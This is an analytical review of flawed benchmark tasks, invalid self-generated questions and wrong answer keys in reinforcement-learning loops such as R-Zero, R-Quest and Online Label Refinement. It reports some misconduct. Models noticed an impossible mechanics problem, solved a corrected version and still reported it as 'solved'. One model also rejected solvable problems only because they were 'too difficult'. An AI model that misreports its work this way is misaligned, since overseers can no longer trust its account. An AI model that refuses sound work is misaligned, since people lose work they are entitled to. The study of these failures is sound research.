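Most audits don't compare failed tasks with solved ones, because reviewing tasks that models already solve seems like a waste of expert time. Without that comparison, a flaw rate like 59.4% doesn't show how much more likely a task is to be flawed when models keep failing it. For example, OpenAI left 362 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified out of its second review. If all of them are sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed, and a persistently failed task is 3.6 times as likely to be flawed as a task picked at random from the whole benchmark. But Zhang and colleagues found over-strict tests in 34.4% of the tasks that their solver eventually passed. If the 362 tasks were flawed at that rate, 41% of SWE-bench Verified would be flawed, and a persistently failed task would be only 1.4 times as likely to be flawed as a random one.

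The 59.4% figure may be all someone needs to decide whether to discard a failed task. It isn't enough to apply the result to another collection, which may have far fewer flaws to begin with.

### A benchmark whose tasks seldom took the blame

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 186 tasks that was extensively repaired before anyone reported a score. Each task requires a model to build a complete program from a written specification (E2E stands for end to end). Before release, AI reviewers compared every specification with its tests, coding agents attempted the task, and a reviewer examined each failure to decide whether the program or the task was at fault. Another model then fixed the faults in the tasks, over several rounds.

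The team then repeated the examination on 744 attempts, one by each of four models at every task. The judge, Claude Opus 5, found the task at fault for at least one failed test in 29 attempts (3.9%). In 13 of these, the model had also made mistakes, so only 16 attempts (2.2%) would have passed without the disputed tests.

These percentages include successful attempts. Judging by the four models' average scores, roughly 380 of the 744 attempts failed, so 29 is about 8% of the failures. That is still far below the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, but the two figures count different things. The judge assessed single attempts, and Ding and colleagues don't report how many tasks all four models failed or how many of those were flawed. For a closer comparison, they cite an audit of 789 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, in which hidden tests rejected a reasonable solution 24.0% of the time.

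The low figure probably has two explanations, each partly true. The repairs may have removed most of the flaws, and the final judge may have missed some that remained. The judge worked in the same way as the reviewers who guided the repairs, so it would tend to miss what they had missed. It was also one of the four models whose attempts it judged. Ding and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a judge blames the task because it has missed a requirement elsewhere in a long specification.

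### Anthropic's rule of thumb

Anthropic's guide to building evaluations, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, says that when one of the most capable models available has "a 0% pass rate across many trials (i.e. 0% pass@100)", this is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". The guide treats such a result as a reason to recheck the task and its grader, not as proof that either is wrong.

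No audit tests this rule as written, because none isolates tasks that a frontier model failed 100 times. The closest evidence comes from shorter runs of failures.

| Test set | Attempts on each task | Failed tasks reviewed | Task or grader at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 5 by one model, none accepted | 98 | 92% |
| PHYBench | 5 by one model, none accepted | 56 | 95% |
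| Four medical benchmarks | 1 by each of 12 models, none correct | 107 | 61% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 review | 5 leading systems, none successful | 40 | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 review | 64 by one model, some successful | 138 | 59% |

Four of the five figures are above one half, as the rule predicts, and further attempts would usually raise them, as in the earlier invented example. The exception is the 35% from the 2025 review, which the later review suggests was too low. So the rule looks reasonable for the kind of benchmark these auditors examined.

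But the rule holds only if the flawed tasks that never pass outnumber the valid tasks that the model can't solve in 100 attempts. Thorough repairs reduce the number of flawed tasks, so on a collection like E2E-SWE, a long run of zeros may well mean that the program is hard to write. A weaker solver also makes the rule less reliable.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, make the opposite assumption. They tested 17 models on 156 circuit-design problems, with ten attempts each, and treat failure on all ten as a gap in the model's knowledge. This is nearly always right for the weakest model, which never solved 111 of the problems. The 17 models together solved all but six of the 156, so another model solved at least 105 of those 111. The pattern is different for the strongest models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all ten attempts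 on only eight problems, including the six that no model solved. Liu and colleagues attribute the six to complex reasoning about timing or to "non-standard specifications", and they report no check for flaws. Under Anthropic's rule, those six are the first to examine.

Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution for every task, to show that a solution exists and that the graders accept it. This would catch an answer key that no derivation can reach or a test that nothing can pass. It would not catch the pylint task, whose original fix passes every test. That task's description gives no way to learn the name `get_annotation`, and its author would be unlikely to notice because they already know the name. The blind check that Dan and colleagues used is designed to catch this kind of gap, since the second engineer sees only the text. But their review took 23 engineers 404 hours for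 731 tasks, and a proposer can write that many problems in a single training run.

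## R-Zero and R-Quest: problems without a reference answer

The benchmark auditors always had an answer key or tests to check, but a model that writes mathematics questions in words has at best an answer it worked out itself. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) see no reason to trust that answer over the solver's, because the proposer and solver usually start from the same model. For arithmetic and algebra, their proposer writes only the question, and a vote among the solver's attempts supplies the answer key. R-Zero, which several later systems build on, also uses a vote.

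### Agreement in place of correctness

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) start with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and train them in turn with GRPO. To score a question, the current solver answers it ten times. The most frequent answer, the majority answer, becomes the key. The share of attempts that give this answer, written p̂, takes the place of the pass rate. The proposer's reward is

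r = 1 − 2·|p̂ − 1/2|

minus a penalty if the question is worded like others in the same batch. The updated proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten attempts agree. The solver trains on the kept questions and earns 1 for each new attempt that matches the stored majority answer.

| Attempts giving the majority answer | Proposer's reward before the penalty | Kept for training |
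|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (all answers differ) | 0.2 | No |
| 3 of 10 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 5 of 10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 7 of 10 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | No |

The reward peaks at one half because earlier theoretical work gives a lower bound, proportional to p(1 − p), on what a solver can learn from a problem it has probability p of solving. R-Zero replaces p with p̂, the share of attempts that agree with the majority answer. This share equals the true pass rate only when the majority answer is right. If six attempts share a mistake and the other four are correct, p̂ is 0.6 but the true pass rate is 0.4, and training reinforces the mistake.

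Total failure can't occur when R-Zero scores a question, because the majority answer always matches at least the attempt it came from. The nearest equivalent is ten different answers, which are as hard to interpret as eight scores of zero. Chen and colleagues give their proposer no reward in this case, just as when all answers agree. R-Zero's formula still gives a reward of 0.2, although the filter then drops the question.

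A kept question can still get all zeros later, when the solver makes five fresh attempts at it. If the solver matches the stored answer 30% of the time, all five attempts miss it about 17% of the time. In that case, the zeros show only that the new answers differed from the earlier majority answer.

### The filter as quality control

Huang and colleagues chose the band of three to seven mainly to remove questions that are too easy or too hard, but they also call it "an implicit quality control mechanism". They reason that low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or ill-posed question, or an unreliable majority answer. When they trained without the filter, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.07 to 47.35, and the average on three general reasoning benchmarks from 31.15 to 26.69. Removing the filter brought back the easy questions as well as those with scattered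 answers, so this test can't show how much of the drop came from poor-quality questions.

The keys became less accurate even with the filter in place. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the majority answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. The majority answer was right on 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a separate check with Google's Gemini as the judge, accuracy was 71.0%, 56.2%, 48.8% and 42.2% over four rounds. The two checks differ by 14 percentage points in the third round, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but it fell steeply in both.

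Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions. As evidence, they report that the first-round solver's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 59% to 47% over the three rounds of questions. But this measurement can't distinguish harder questions from flawed ones, because a growing share of questions with no right answer would produce the same drop. GPT-4o had to answer every question, and a solver is unlikely to give the same answer to a meaningless one.

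Training eventually made the models worse, after the first round for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and after the third for one with 4 billion. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answer keys were the main cause, because the smaller model began to decline when 70.6% of its keys were right, while the larger one kept improving until that figure had fallen to 48.8%. They suspect a loss of diversity and a growing bias, which can occur when a model trains only on its own output.

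### Why disagreement selects flawed questions

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (October 2026), a team that included R-Zero's lead author, ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They drew 200 questions from each of the first five rounds, before filtering, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that the filter kept (in this study, those with agreement between 0.3 and 0.8), 27.64% were valid.

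If that last figure comes from the same 200 questions, about 34 of the 123 questions the filter kept were valid. The filter would then have kept 74% of the invalid questions but only 43% of the valid ones.

A small change to the 10! problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the proposer asks how many *proper* divisors of 10! are perfect squares. Every definition of a proper divisor excludes 10! itself, which isn't a square, but some definitions also exclude 1. The answer is 30 or 29 depending on the definition, and a competent solver's attempts may split evenly between them. If they do, the agreement rate is 0.5, the proposer receives the full reward, and the filter keeps the question. If the same solver always answers the original question correctly, the proposer gets no reward for it and the filter drops it.

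The imbalance can grow as training continues. With practice, the solver's answers to clear questions agree more often, and those questions leave the band. Ambiguous questions can remain, because mathematical skill does not reveal which definition the proposer was using. Training may settle the solver on one definition, but only because that definition happened to win the vote. The proposer's reward is highest for questions that still divide the solver's answers.

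Li and colleagues classified 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training sets and found that only 23.9% were ambiguous in this narrow sense, while 28.9% were contradictory, 27.5% had no solution and 13.7% lacked necessary information. A contradictory question can also lead the solver to different answers, because different attempts ignore different conditions. Huang and colleagues' argument holds for questions so unclear that hardly any two answers match, but a question with two or three tempting answers falls inside the band.

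To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two matched sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second set while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The two runs progressed similarly at first and then diverged. The model trained on the original set finished with an average score of 46.54, compared with 49.91 for the one trained on the repaired set. The untrained model scores 46.17, so training on the original set barely improved it, even though 60% of the questions were valid.

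A repair gives a question both a clear statement and a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether confusing statements or meaningless answer keys caused the harm. The much stronger model that rewrote the questions may also have improved them in other ways. Still, the 3.37-point difference is about half the total gain in R-Zero's original experiments on the same base model, so invalid questions are hard to dismiss as a minor problem.

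Evidence also supported Huang and colleagues' suspicion about diversity. In a sample of 200 filtered questions from the fifth round, three types of exercise accounted for 59.5%. R-Zero's penalty for similar wording missed much of this repetition because the proposer changed the phrasing and the numbers. The penalty split the most common type into 22 clusters.

### Teaching the solver to answer INVALID

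Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, lets the solver reject a question. They sampled questions from R-Zero's training sets and had GPT-5.6-Sol label them, which produced 923 valid questions with checked answers and 1,317 invalid ones. They set aside 297 of these for testing and trained the solver on the rest before the loop began. The solver had to answer each valid question and write INVALID for the others. They instructed it not to write INVALID merely because a problem was difficult.

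A correct answer or a correct rejection earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. Rejecting a valid question costs 0.5, which is meant to discourage the solver from rejecting everything it finds difficult. Elementary probability shows how much protection this gives to hard problems. Let v be the probability that a question is valid, as far as the solver can tell, and let a be its chance of answering correctly if the question is valid. An answer then earns v·a on average. Writing INVALID earns 1 with probability 1 − v and loses 0.5 with probability v, which comes to 1 − 1.5v. INVALID therefore pays better when

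v < 1 / (1.5 + a)

If the solver is certain to solve the problem when it is valid, a is 1, and INVALID has the higher expected reward only when the chance of validity is below 40%. If the solver can't solve the problem, a is 0 and the threshold rises to 67%. The reward therefore favours rejecting a problem that the solver can't solve, even when the problem is somewhat more likely to be valid than not. With a penalty of 1 instead of 0.5, the 67% threshold would be 50%.

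The trained solver then judges every new question in the loop:

1. The solver responds nine times, with INVALID as an option. If u, the share of INVALID responses, is more than half, the system discards the question and gives the proposer 1/2 − u, a negative reward.
2. If the question passes, the solver makes ten ordinary attempts at it. The proposer receives the smaller of s and 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that give the majority answer.
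3. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others from the batch. If it finds the same type of exercise among them, the reward from the second step becomes 0.

To train the solver itself, R-Quest keeps questions that pass the validity vote and have an agreement rate between 0.3 and 0.8. The vote adds a check before R-Zero's filter, but the answer keys are still majority answers. Questions from the original labelled set make up 10% of each round's training data so that the solver keeps practising rejecting invalid questions.

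### Ten rounds with and without the check

On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero reached its best mathematics average, 49.10, in the third round. By the tenth round, that average had fallen to 34.60, well below the untrained model. R-Quest reached its highest average, 51.92, in the tenth round, and scored above R-Zero's best in every round. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system and compared the best averages over five rounds.

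| Version | Best mathematics average in five rounds |
|---|---|
| R-Quest | 51.64 |
| Without the check for repeated exercises | 51.02 |
| Without the validity vote | 50.27 |
| With a validity judge that never updates | 49.93 |
| Without either check (R-Zero) | 49.10 |
| Untrained model | 46.17 |

The differences over five rounds are small, and some could be noise. Over ten rounds the validity vote mattered more. Without it, performance collapsed in the later rounds. Without the check for repetition, performance declined less and stayed above that of the untrained model. Using a judge that never updated gave slightly worse results in mathematics than having no validity vote, but better results on code and general reasoning. A solver's ability to judge questions may need to improve as fast as the proposer does.

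R-Quest's questions also improved. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 88.0% of its unfiltered questions valid in the first round and between 94.5% and 97.5% in rounds four through ten, compared with 49.0% for R-Zero in round ten. The majority answers remained much less reliable than the questions. On valid questions from the tenth round, R-Quest's majority answer was correct 54.69% of the time before the agreement filter, compared with 2.06% for R-Zero. A valid question with a wrong majority answer can pass every check in the system.

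Experiments with code suggest why checking problems before training on them can matter so much. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short Python programs and predict their output, and rewarded each prediction only for agreeing with the others. The check admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Accuracy rose from about 14% to 67% with this check and fell below 1% without it. Admitting just 5% of the programs that had failed the check widened the gap between agreement and correctness during training from 0.16 to 0.44, although accuracy on separate test problems held up until a much larger share was admitted. R-Quest has no program that can certify a question written in words, so its check depends on the solver's judgment.

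### Sound problems that the solver rejects

On the 297 test questions, that judgment wrongly rejected about 40% of the valid ones. Li and colleagues don't report this rate directly, but it follows from two figures they give for the solver from the tenth round. The solver correctly rejected 86.36% of the invalid questions, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.93%. Its success rate on valid questions was therefore 2 × 72.93 − 86.36, or about 59.5%, which means it accepted 72 of the 121 valid questions and rejected 49.

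This figure comes from one response per question, whereas the loop takes a majority vote over nine. Voting makes a wrong rejection less likely when the solver makes that error only occasionally, but more likely when it makes the error in most of its responses. If the solver rejects a particular valid problem in 60% of its responses, a majority of nine will reject it 73% of the time. Li and colleagues don't break the results down by difficulty, but the reward calculation suggests that rejections would be more common among valid problems that the solver can't solve. These are the problems that are most important to distinguish from flawed ones in a training loop.

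As the proposer improves, a rejection also becomes weaker evidence of a flaw. Suppose 95% of questions are valid, about the level R-Quest reached, and the solver makes errors at the same rates as on the test set. Out of 100 questions, it would reject about 38 valid and 4 invalid ones, so nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. The true proportion of mistaken rejections is probably lower, because the test questions come from R-Zero's filtered sets and R-Quest penalizes its proposer for questions that the solver rejects. Even if the solver wrongly rejected only 10% of valid questions, more than two thirds of its rejections would still be mistakes.

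Such mistakes would also affect the proposer, which loses reward whenever the solver rejects a sound but unfamiliar problem. The proposer could respond by writing problems that look familiar, and a high validity rate wouldn't reveal the change. The continued gains on benchmarks suggest that this hasn't stopped R-Quest from learning, but they can't be used to tell what it failed to learn.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, warn that a model unable to solve a difficult problem may also be unable to tell whether the problem is well formed. Their system still discards problems that the model judges invalid, but it gives accepted problems less weight when the model was unsure they were valid. This weighting helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

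### How much depends on GPT-5.6-Sol

R-Quest calls no stronger model once the loop is running, but its solver learned to recognize invalid questions from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels. GPT-5.6-Sol also repaired the questions for the matched experiment, measured validity in every round, and provided the reference answers for checking the majority answers. The rise to about 95% valid questions therefore partly measures how well R-Quest learned GPT-5.6-Sol's standard. The benchmark scores are better evidence because their answer keys don't come from that model.

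The labelling method could also count hard questions as invalid. GPT-5.6-Sol could mark a question as one it couldn't judge reliably, and Li and colleagues treated those questions as invalid. They also dropped valid questions whose answers they couldn't verify. These choices probably affected few questions written by a model with 4 billion parameters, but they would matter more if the proposer were nearly as strong as the labeller.

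Some outside information may be hard to avoid. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes another extension of R-Zero, which shows the proposer a few human-labelled examples and also trains the solver on such examples. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the base model, the extension scored 3.0 points higher than R-Zero.

### Can models recognise an unsolvable problem?

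Studies that plant known flaws in problems can test rejections without relying on one model's labels. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built pairs of solvable and unsolvable puzzles, such as mazes and number games, and used exhaustive search or other programs to confirm which puzzles were solvable. They also inserted contradictions into problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and checked the test problems by hand. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the same rewards as R-Quest, including the penalty of 0.5 for rejecting a solvable problem.

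The share of unsolvable problems that the model recognised rose from 38.8% to 87.5% overall, but only from 14.8% to 40.4% on the AIME problems. The test puzzles came from the same families as the training puzzles, which probably made their flaws easier to recognise. Much larger models did little or no better on the AIME problems. GPT-5.1, set to low reasoning effort, had the highest rate at 42.5%, and Gemini 3 reached only 21.2%, although it solved 95% of the solvable AIME problems. R-Quest's 86% on mathematics questions is not directly comparable with the 40.4%, because its test questions contain the natural mistakes of a small model, while Peng and colleagues designed their contradictions to fit the style of a real competition problem.

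The same experiments help explain why R-Quest keeps returning to its labelled questions, since a solver trained only on questions with answers tends to answer unsolvable ones too. When Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on solvable problems, its accuracy on solvable problems more than doubled, but its detection rate for unsolvable ones fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. In a smaller model trained without unsolvable examples, adding the penalty for false rejections cut detection from 68.8% to 4.2%.

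Peng and colleagues also let the model say that a problem is beyond its capabilities. They reward this reply when the share of correct attempts in the group is below a target, which rises during training, and penalize it when the share is above the target. R-Quest's solver has no such option, so when it can't solve a sound problem, it must either guess or write INVALID. Adding the option would require a correct answer key to measure the share of correct attempts, and R-Quest has checked keys only for its labelled questions.

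Whether a model calls a problem unsolvable also depends on whether the prompt allows that answer. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested models on 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants. Under an ordinary prompt, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model identified only about a quarter of the unsolvable ones. Telling models they could call a problem unsolvable raised that rate sharply for every model tested. Two models adapted to French or Greek also rejected more solvable problems in that language, so the permission seems to have made them readier to reject problems in general.

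Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem was solvable. On unsolvable problems in English, the classifier agreed with the Qwen3 model's written verdict 48% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 77% when the model had permission. Some flaws that the model missed in its answers were therefore detectable in its activations. But the classifier learned from the true labels, so it may pick up information that the model doesn't use.

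A model can even describe a flaw in a problem and still answer it. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was solvable and the other had a change that made it physically impossible, which two independent calculations confirmed. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent Anthropic models gave 90 replies to the impossible problems and failed to reject the problem in 12. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported the original as solved.

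Eight of the 11 concerned one type of problem, in which one end of a beam lifts off the ground but a gauge reading indicates that this end moved down. All eight replies gave the solution for the lifted beam without using the gauge reading. In a system like R-Zero, such identical corrections would look like strong agreement on a sound question.

Yang and Wang later let four of the models label a problem "flawed" and asked them to name the defect. With this option, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but it solved 19 of the solvable versions, down from 24, and rejected two of those. GPT-5.6-Sol had rejected all 30 without the option. This is some reassurance about R-Quest's labels, though mechanics problems differ from a small model's mathematics questions.

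The models' stated reasons were more informative than their verdicts. Thirteen of the models rejected impossible problems a total of 279 times and named the planted flaw in 275 of those cases. The remaining model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 solvable ones, and the only reason it gave each time was that the calculation was too difficult to do by hand. R-Quest's vote counts the word INVALID regardless of the reasoning before it, so those 14 refusals would count as evidence that the problems were flawed.

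## Replacing a suspect answer with the model's own majority answer

R-Zero relies on majority answers because its questions have no answer key. A system that has keys can use the majority answer to check them. Suppose the key to the 10! problem is 60, but the solver keeps missing it and increasingly answers 30 as training continues. This growing agreement suggests that the key is wrong, and a training program can then replace the key or delete the problem.

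### Inactive and active wrong keys

Yang and colleagues call a wrong key inactive if the solver has zero probability of giving that answer, and active otherwise. Under this definition, nearly every wrong key is active, because a language model gives almost any short answer some tiny probability. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the answer appears among the attempts made during training.

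The same key can therefore change from inactive to active. The table shows a hypothetical solver improving at the 10! problem, with the key wrongly set to 60.

| How the solver works | Chance that one attempt ends in 60 | Chance that at least one of eight does |
|---|---|---|
| Lists divisors and loses track | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Multiplies the choices for each prime, often mishandling the 7 | 12.5% | 66% |
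| Multiplies the choices and rarely slips | 1% | 8% |

The key has almost no effect on the weakest solver, but it begins to affect training once the solver has learned the right method and still makes mistakes. GRPO then rewards the slip each time it occurs, so the solver may never reach the last row.

*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) works out the strength of this effect for speech recognition. Under GRPO, a wrong label influences the model roughly in proportion to the chance that the model reproduces the error, whereas ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model toward the error every time. The paper calls the GRPO mechanism "self-limiting rather than self-correcting" because an attempt that contains the error still earns a reward.

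### What wrong keys cost

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the supposedly wrong keys in an earlier study's data were right. That study was among those suggesting that wrong keys hardly matter. A model trained entirely on its "wrong" keys came within 5% of the accuracy that correct keys gave on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection.

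The keys were answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had failed to match the original key. Of the first 20 that Zhu and Kang checked, 8 were correct. They had failed to match because some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and because the comparison program sometimes marked equal expressions as different. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, repeated the comparison with a program and a second model, and read samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

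The same model scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on AIME when trained on these problems than when trained with correct keys. This was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

These keys were active because they came from the model's own mistakes. During training, the model earned an average reward 149% higher on the wrong keys than on correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Given several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems after training than before.

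Ordinary human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query. Models trained on the original set were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set.

Wrong answer keys did less harm in other experiments. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced some keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most of their settings, up to 30% wrong keys made little difference. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% wrong keys, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse when at least 50% of keys were wrong.

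Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement in this literature to differences in the kind of error used. Studies that report robustness often flipped rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers. That difference can't explain the results of Rahman and colleagues, who also used the model's own wrong answers. Part of the explanation may be that they kept only problems the model had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so the model was able to solve every problem, which isn't guaranteed when a proposer generates them.

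Rahman and colleagues also found that a Llama model's training rewards in mathematics looked nearly the same whatever the share of wrong keys. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that the keys are correct.

### How Online Label Refinement works

Zhu and Kang tested five modified versions of GRPO with half the answer keys wrong, and none consistently beat the plain version. The modified versions change how GRPO samples or weights attempts, but they leave the wrong key in place. Yang and colleagues propose Online Label Refinement (OLR), which replaces the key.

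OLR depends on a pattern that Yang and colleagues observed in runs with half the keys wrong. Early in training, the solver's majority answer became correct more often even on problems with wrong keys. Learning to factor numbers on correctly keyed problems, for instance, would also help with 10!. Later, the problems with wrong keys fell behind. OLR tries to use the correct answers before that happens, in these steps:

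1. In each epoch, or pass through the training set, the solver makes eight attempts at a problem. OLR records the majority answer and the share of attempts that give it.
2. For the first five epochs, training uses the stored key.
3. From the sixth epoch, OLR fits a straight line to all the recorded shares. The slope must be above 0.05, which means that agreement has grown by more than five percentage points per epoch.
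4. The current majority answer must also be the one that has most often been the majority so far.
5. If the problem passes both tests, the majority answer serves as the key for that epoch. Otherwise the stored key does.

With p_t for the share in epoch t, and bars for averages, the slope is

S = Σ(t − t̄)(p_t − p̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Suppose the 10! problem has the key 60, no attempt ever reaches 60, and the record looks like this (the numbers are invented):

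| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 12 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Attempts giving it, out of 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The shares run from 0.25 to 0.75, and their slope is 1.6875/17.5, or 0.096. The answer 30 has been the majority in five of the six epochs. Both tests pass, so 30 becomes the answer key in epoch 6. With the new key, the six attempts that answered 30 each get an advantage of 0.58, and the other two each get −1.73.

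When a problem is too hard for the solver, its answers usually stay scattered. When they do, the most common answer accounts for only about one or two of every eight attempts, the slope stays near zero, and OLR keeps the problem's original answer key. OLR can therefore treat two problems differently even if every attempt at both fails.

The slope test also leaves the most obvious wrong keys uncorrected, because agreement that starts high has little room to grow. If the solver answers 30 in seven of its eight attempts in the first epoch and in all eight from then on, the agreement is stronger than in the table, but the slope in epoch 6 is only 0.018 and the key stays at 60. Such keys do little harm while no attempt gives them as its answer.

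A replacement can also expire, because OLR repeats the tests in every epoch. If all eight attempts in the example gave 30 from epoch 7 on, the slope would fall below 0.05 in epoch 17 and the key would return to 60.

### Gains with 10% to 90% wrong keys

Yang and colleagues tested OLR on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 problems from DAPO-Math and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the keys. For inactive keys, they used text that the solver was unlikely to produce. For active keys, they waited for the solver to give a wrong answer and used that as the key. The active keys therefore changed with the solver's mistakes, whereas a wrong key in a real collection stays the same.

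The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8.

| Wrong keys | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR raised the score in every row. With 50% inactive wrong keys, the score rose from 36.1 to 44.9, about what plain GRPO achieved with 10% wrong. The majority answer was correct more than 90% of the time on problems where OLR used it as the key, and less than 80% of the time on the others. Dropping either test lowered the accuracy of the answers OLR used by about 20 points.

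The stored keys were useful even when half of them were wrong. Training on majority answers alone, with no keys, gave a score of 36.9, well below OLR's 44.9 and 41.9.

The size of the gain is less certain, because it depends heavily on the slope threshold. With 50% inactive wrong keys, thresholds of 0.025 and 0.075 gave scores of 40.2 and 39.4 instead of 44.9. With active keys, a threshold of 0.025 gave 35.4, no better than plain GRPO. Someone training on a new collection would not know the best threshold in advance. On the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, scores rose only from 46.8 to 47.1 with inactive keys and from 40.5 to 41.7 with active ones. With 4,000 problems instead of 800, the smaller model gained 5.6 and 3.6 points.

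*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the method that also compares the majority answer with the current key. The majority answer must reach a minimum reliability and beat the key by a set margin. Accepted corrections go into the dataset for the next round of training, so they no longer expire when the slope flattens. The largest gains in *DE-Venus* are identical to those in the original experiments, so they don't look like an independent replication.

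Zhu and Kang agree with Yang and colleagues that wrong keys reduce what a model learns, and that the model's own mistakes make harmful keys. Both teams also found that established remedies mostly fail. In Yang and colleagues' tests with active keys, only one of four earlier methods raised the score, by 1.1 points. Another, which trains on the problems with the smallest loss, lowered it by 17.4 points. This happened partly because a small loss in this kind of training often means that all the attempts at a problem failed or all succeeded.

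Zhu and Kang conclude that current algorithms can't make up for bad keys and that people must clean the data, but they did not test OLR. Its results suggest that their conclusion is too broad for collections in which the solver can already find many of the right answers. At 90% active wrong keys, however, even OLR left the model's performance roughly unchanged.

The two sets of experiments also seem to conflict on keys that the model rarely produces. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as keys for every problem, accuracy fell well below that of the untrained model. Yang and colleagues still saw a gain of more than 11 points when 90% of the keys were inactive. Two differences may explain this. Yang and colleagues left 80 problems with correct keys, and their inactive keys were text that hardly any attempt would match. A random number occasionally matches an answer by chance, and if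 every key is random, training can reward only those chance matches.

### When the majority is wrong

Yang and colleagues prove that correct answers can gain on active wrong keys under certain assumptions. The main one is that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong key. Another is that training on correctly keyed problems also makes correct answers more likely on the others. If γ is the strength of this spillover, ρ the share of wrong keys, and G_c and G_n the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly keyed problems, then the correct answer gains ground when

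ρ < γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. Above the limit, the wrong keys win.

The main assumption fails when the solver shares the mistake in the key. A solver that rounds up half of each exponent will answer 60 far more often than 30, so it will match a key of 60 and earn rewards. The training log then records these answers as correct, so nothing prompts anyone to check the key.

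A shared misconception can also lead OLR to overwrite a correct key. Suppose the correct key is 30, no attempt reaches it, and the number of attempts out of 8 that answer 60 is 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 over six epochs. The slope is 0.096, as in the earlier example, and the majority answer never changes, so OLR replaces 30 with 60.

Even when the main assumption holds, the majority answer can be wrong. The assumption compares the correct answer only with the key, but the correct answer must beat every other answer to win the vote. Suppose 10% of attempts end in the correct answer, 30, while 0.1% end in the key, 60, and 40% end in 12 because of a different mistake. The correct answer is a hundred times likelier than the key, but the majority answer will usually be 12. Yang and colleagues' proof that OLR picks correct replacements assumes that the correct answer is likelier than any other.

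The theory also excludes problems whose correct answer the solver never produces, which Yang and colleagues consider out of scope because the solver would need outside knowledge to learn from them. In a loop that generates its own problems, a filter should keep these out-of-reach problems. A new answer key also cannot repair a contradictory question, like many of those that R-Zero's proposer wrote.

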